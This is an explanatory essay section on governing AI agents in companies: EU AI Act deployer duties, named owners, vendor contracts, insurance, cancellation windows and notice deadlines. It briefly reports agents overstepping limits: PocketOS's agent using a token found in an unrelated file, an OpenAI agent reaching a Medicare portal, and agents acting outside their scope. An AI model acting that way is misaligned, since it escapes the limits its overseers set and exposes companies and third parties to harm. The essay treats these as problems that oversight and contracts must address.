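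### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

Legislation can settle some of these duties in advance. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. If the system is high-risk, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for using it
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
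- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that the deployer controls them

The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their purpose. They fall into two groups, AI for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that buys office chairs wouldn't be, however many credentials it held.

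An amending law that came into force in July postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The same law postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, deployers mostly have to rely on contracts, general law and rules for their own industry.

Even when the duties apply, they won't fully solve the problem of combined authority. They cover each high-risk system separately, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone to review what a company's systems can do together. If a vendor holds the agent's logs, the deployer's duty to keep them may cover very little. Human oversight is also hard to verify afterwards. Solozobov points out that a record that someone intervened doesn't show whether they exercised real judgement.

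### Naming an owner

If each agent has a named owner, someone at the company has to explain what it did. The owner should know the agent's purpose, approve its instructions and be able to shut it down, since otherwise they would be blamed for harm they couldn't stop. Naming an owner works best when one agent causes the harm. It fails if the logs contain only a shared key or an employee's login, because the company can't tell whose agent acted and each owner can plausibly blame another's.

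In the case of the invented supplier, one person might own the agent that maintains the records and another the agent that pays. Each could show that their own agent did its job. The company therefore also needs an owner for the combination, who reviews any new permission against those already granted and sets the limits that all the agents share. In a large company, nobody could follow every system, so one person might do this just for purchasing, from the first quote to the final payment.

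This second appointment weakens the third premise of the many-hands argument, because somebody now has a duty to know. But the owner can't assess a permission that isn't on the list. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file would probably have escaped the review. The owner also needs a dated history of the agent's permissions, because today's permissions don't show what the agent could do on the day of the payment. Without that history, a company might blame the owner for a combination of permissions that somebody created later, or excuse the owner for one they approved.

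### Contract terms between organisations

Contracts can settle who pays, but the amount may be small. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. The figure comes secondhand from a personal blog, so it needs caution. If it is right, a company that pays $500 a month for an agent could recover at most $6,000, which would cover the invented supplier but only a small part of $100,000 in excess furniture orders.

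Goryachev also reports that buyers now demand kill switches, audit trails and advance notice of model changes. The audit trail matters most after a loss, when the company may have to show that the agent departed from its instructions in order to claim against the vendor. The only record of what the agent read may be on the vendor's servers. The contract should give the company a right to those records, because a right to compensation is of little use without them. It should also specify how long the vendor keeps them and which version of the model was running.

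Insurance can cover some of what a vendor won't. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched policies in May 2025 for claims against businesses whose AI products perform badly. An insurer will probably want much the same evidence as a court, including evidence of how the product was supposed to perform.

A company can also agree with its suppliers on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if only one party follows the agreed procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a company and a supplier might agree to confirm any order more than twice the usual size. If the company follows the procedure and the supplier skips it, the company may not have to accept 1,000 chairs instead of 100.

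The company would need a record that it followed the procedure, and the only evidence that the supplier didn't follow it might be in the supplier's own records. An automatic receipt wouldn't be enough, because under the Act an acknowledgement proves that a message arrived, but not that the content received matches the content sent. The procedure also wouldn't help with ten correct orders that together exceed a budget, since none of them contains an error.

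Who a contract can bind depends on where the agents operate. Within an agreed marketplace, every participant can accept the same terms, but on the open internet an agent may deal with an organisation that hasn't accepted any. Reid and colleagues find that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks there, and they leave it to policymakers to decide whether to intervene.

### Time to cancel and a duty to notify

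A cancellation period gives a company time to add up its commitments before they become final. In the furniture example, a right to cancel within 48 hours would let the company keep five orders and drop the others. Suppliers would probably charge for this, because they couldn't safely start work or turn away other buyers until the period ended. The period also has to be longer than the company takes to notice the problem. In Delinea's survey, most organisations took at least a day to catch an agent acting outside its scope.

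The 48-hour cancellation period can start before any person knows about the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic message as received once it reaches the right system in a readable form, even if no individual is aware of it. If the period runs from the supplier's confirmation, and only the purchasing agent reads that mailbox, it could expire before an employee learns of the order. The company would also need reliable timestamps and a current total of its orders. It might not realise from the ten separate confirmations alone that it had a reason to cancel.

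Duties to notify help the affected organisations, which hold the rest of the evidence. A company whose agent has sent a false order or reached the wrong system should tell the affected organisation quickly enough for it to stop the harm and save its logs. News of the OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal took 84 days to reach the Australian government, which shows why a general promise to notify isn't enough.

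A clause requiring one party to notify the other of a problem usually needs a deadline, such as 72 hours after discovery, but it can fail if the contract doesn't define "discovery". A company might count from the end of its investigation, even though an alert had appeared weeks earlier. If it keeps no record of when the first alert arrived and who read it, the other party can't prove that the notice was late. The contract should count the deadline from the first credible alert and require each side to keep that record. It should also require that the notice go to a named person, because a warning sent to the purchasing mailbox might reach only the agent that caused the problem.
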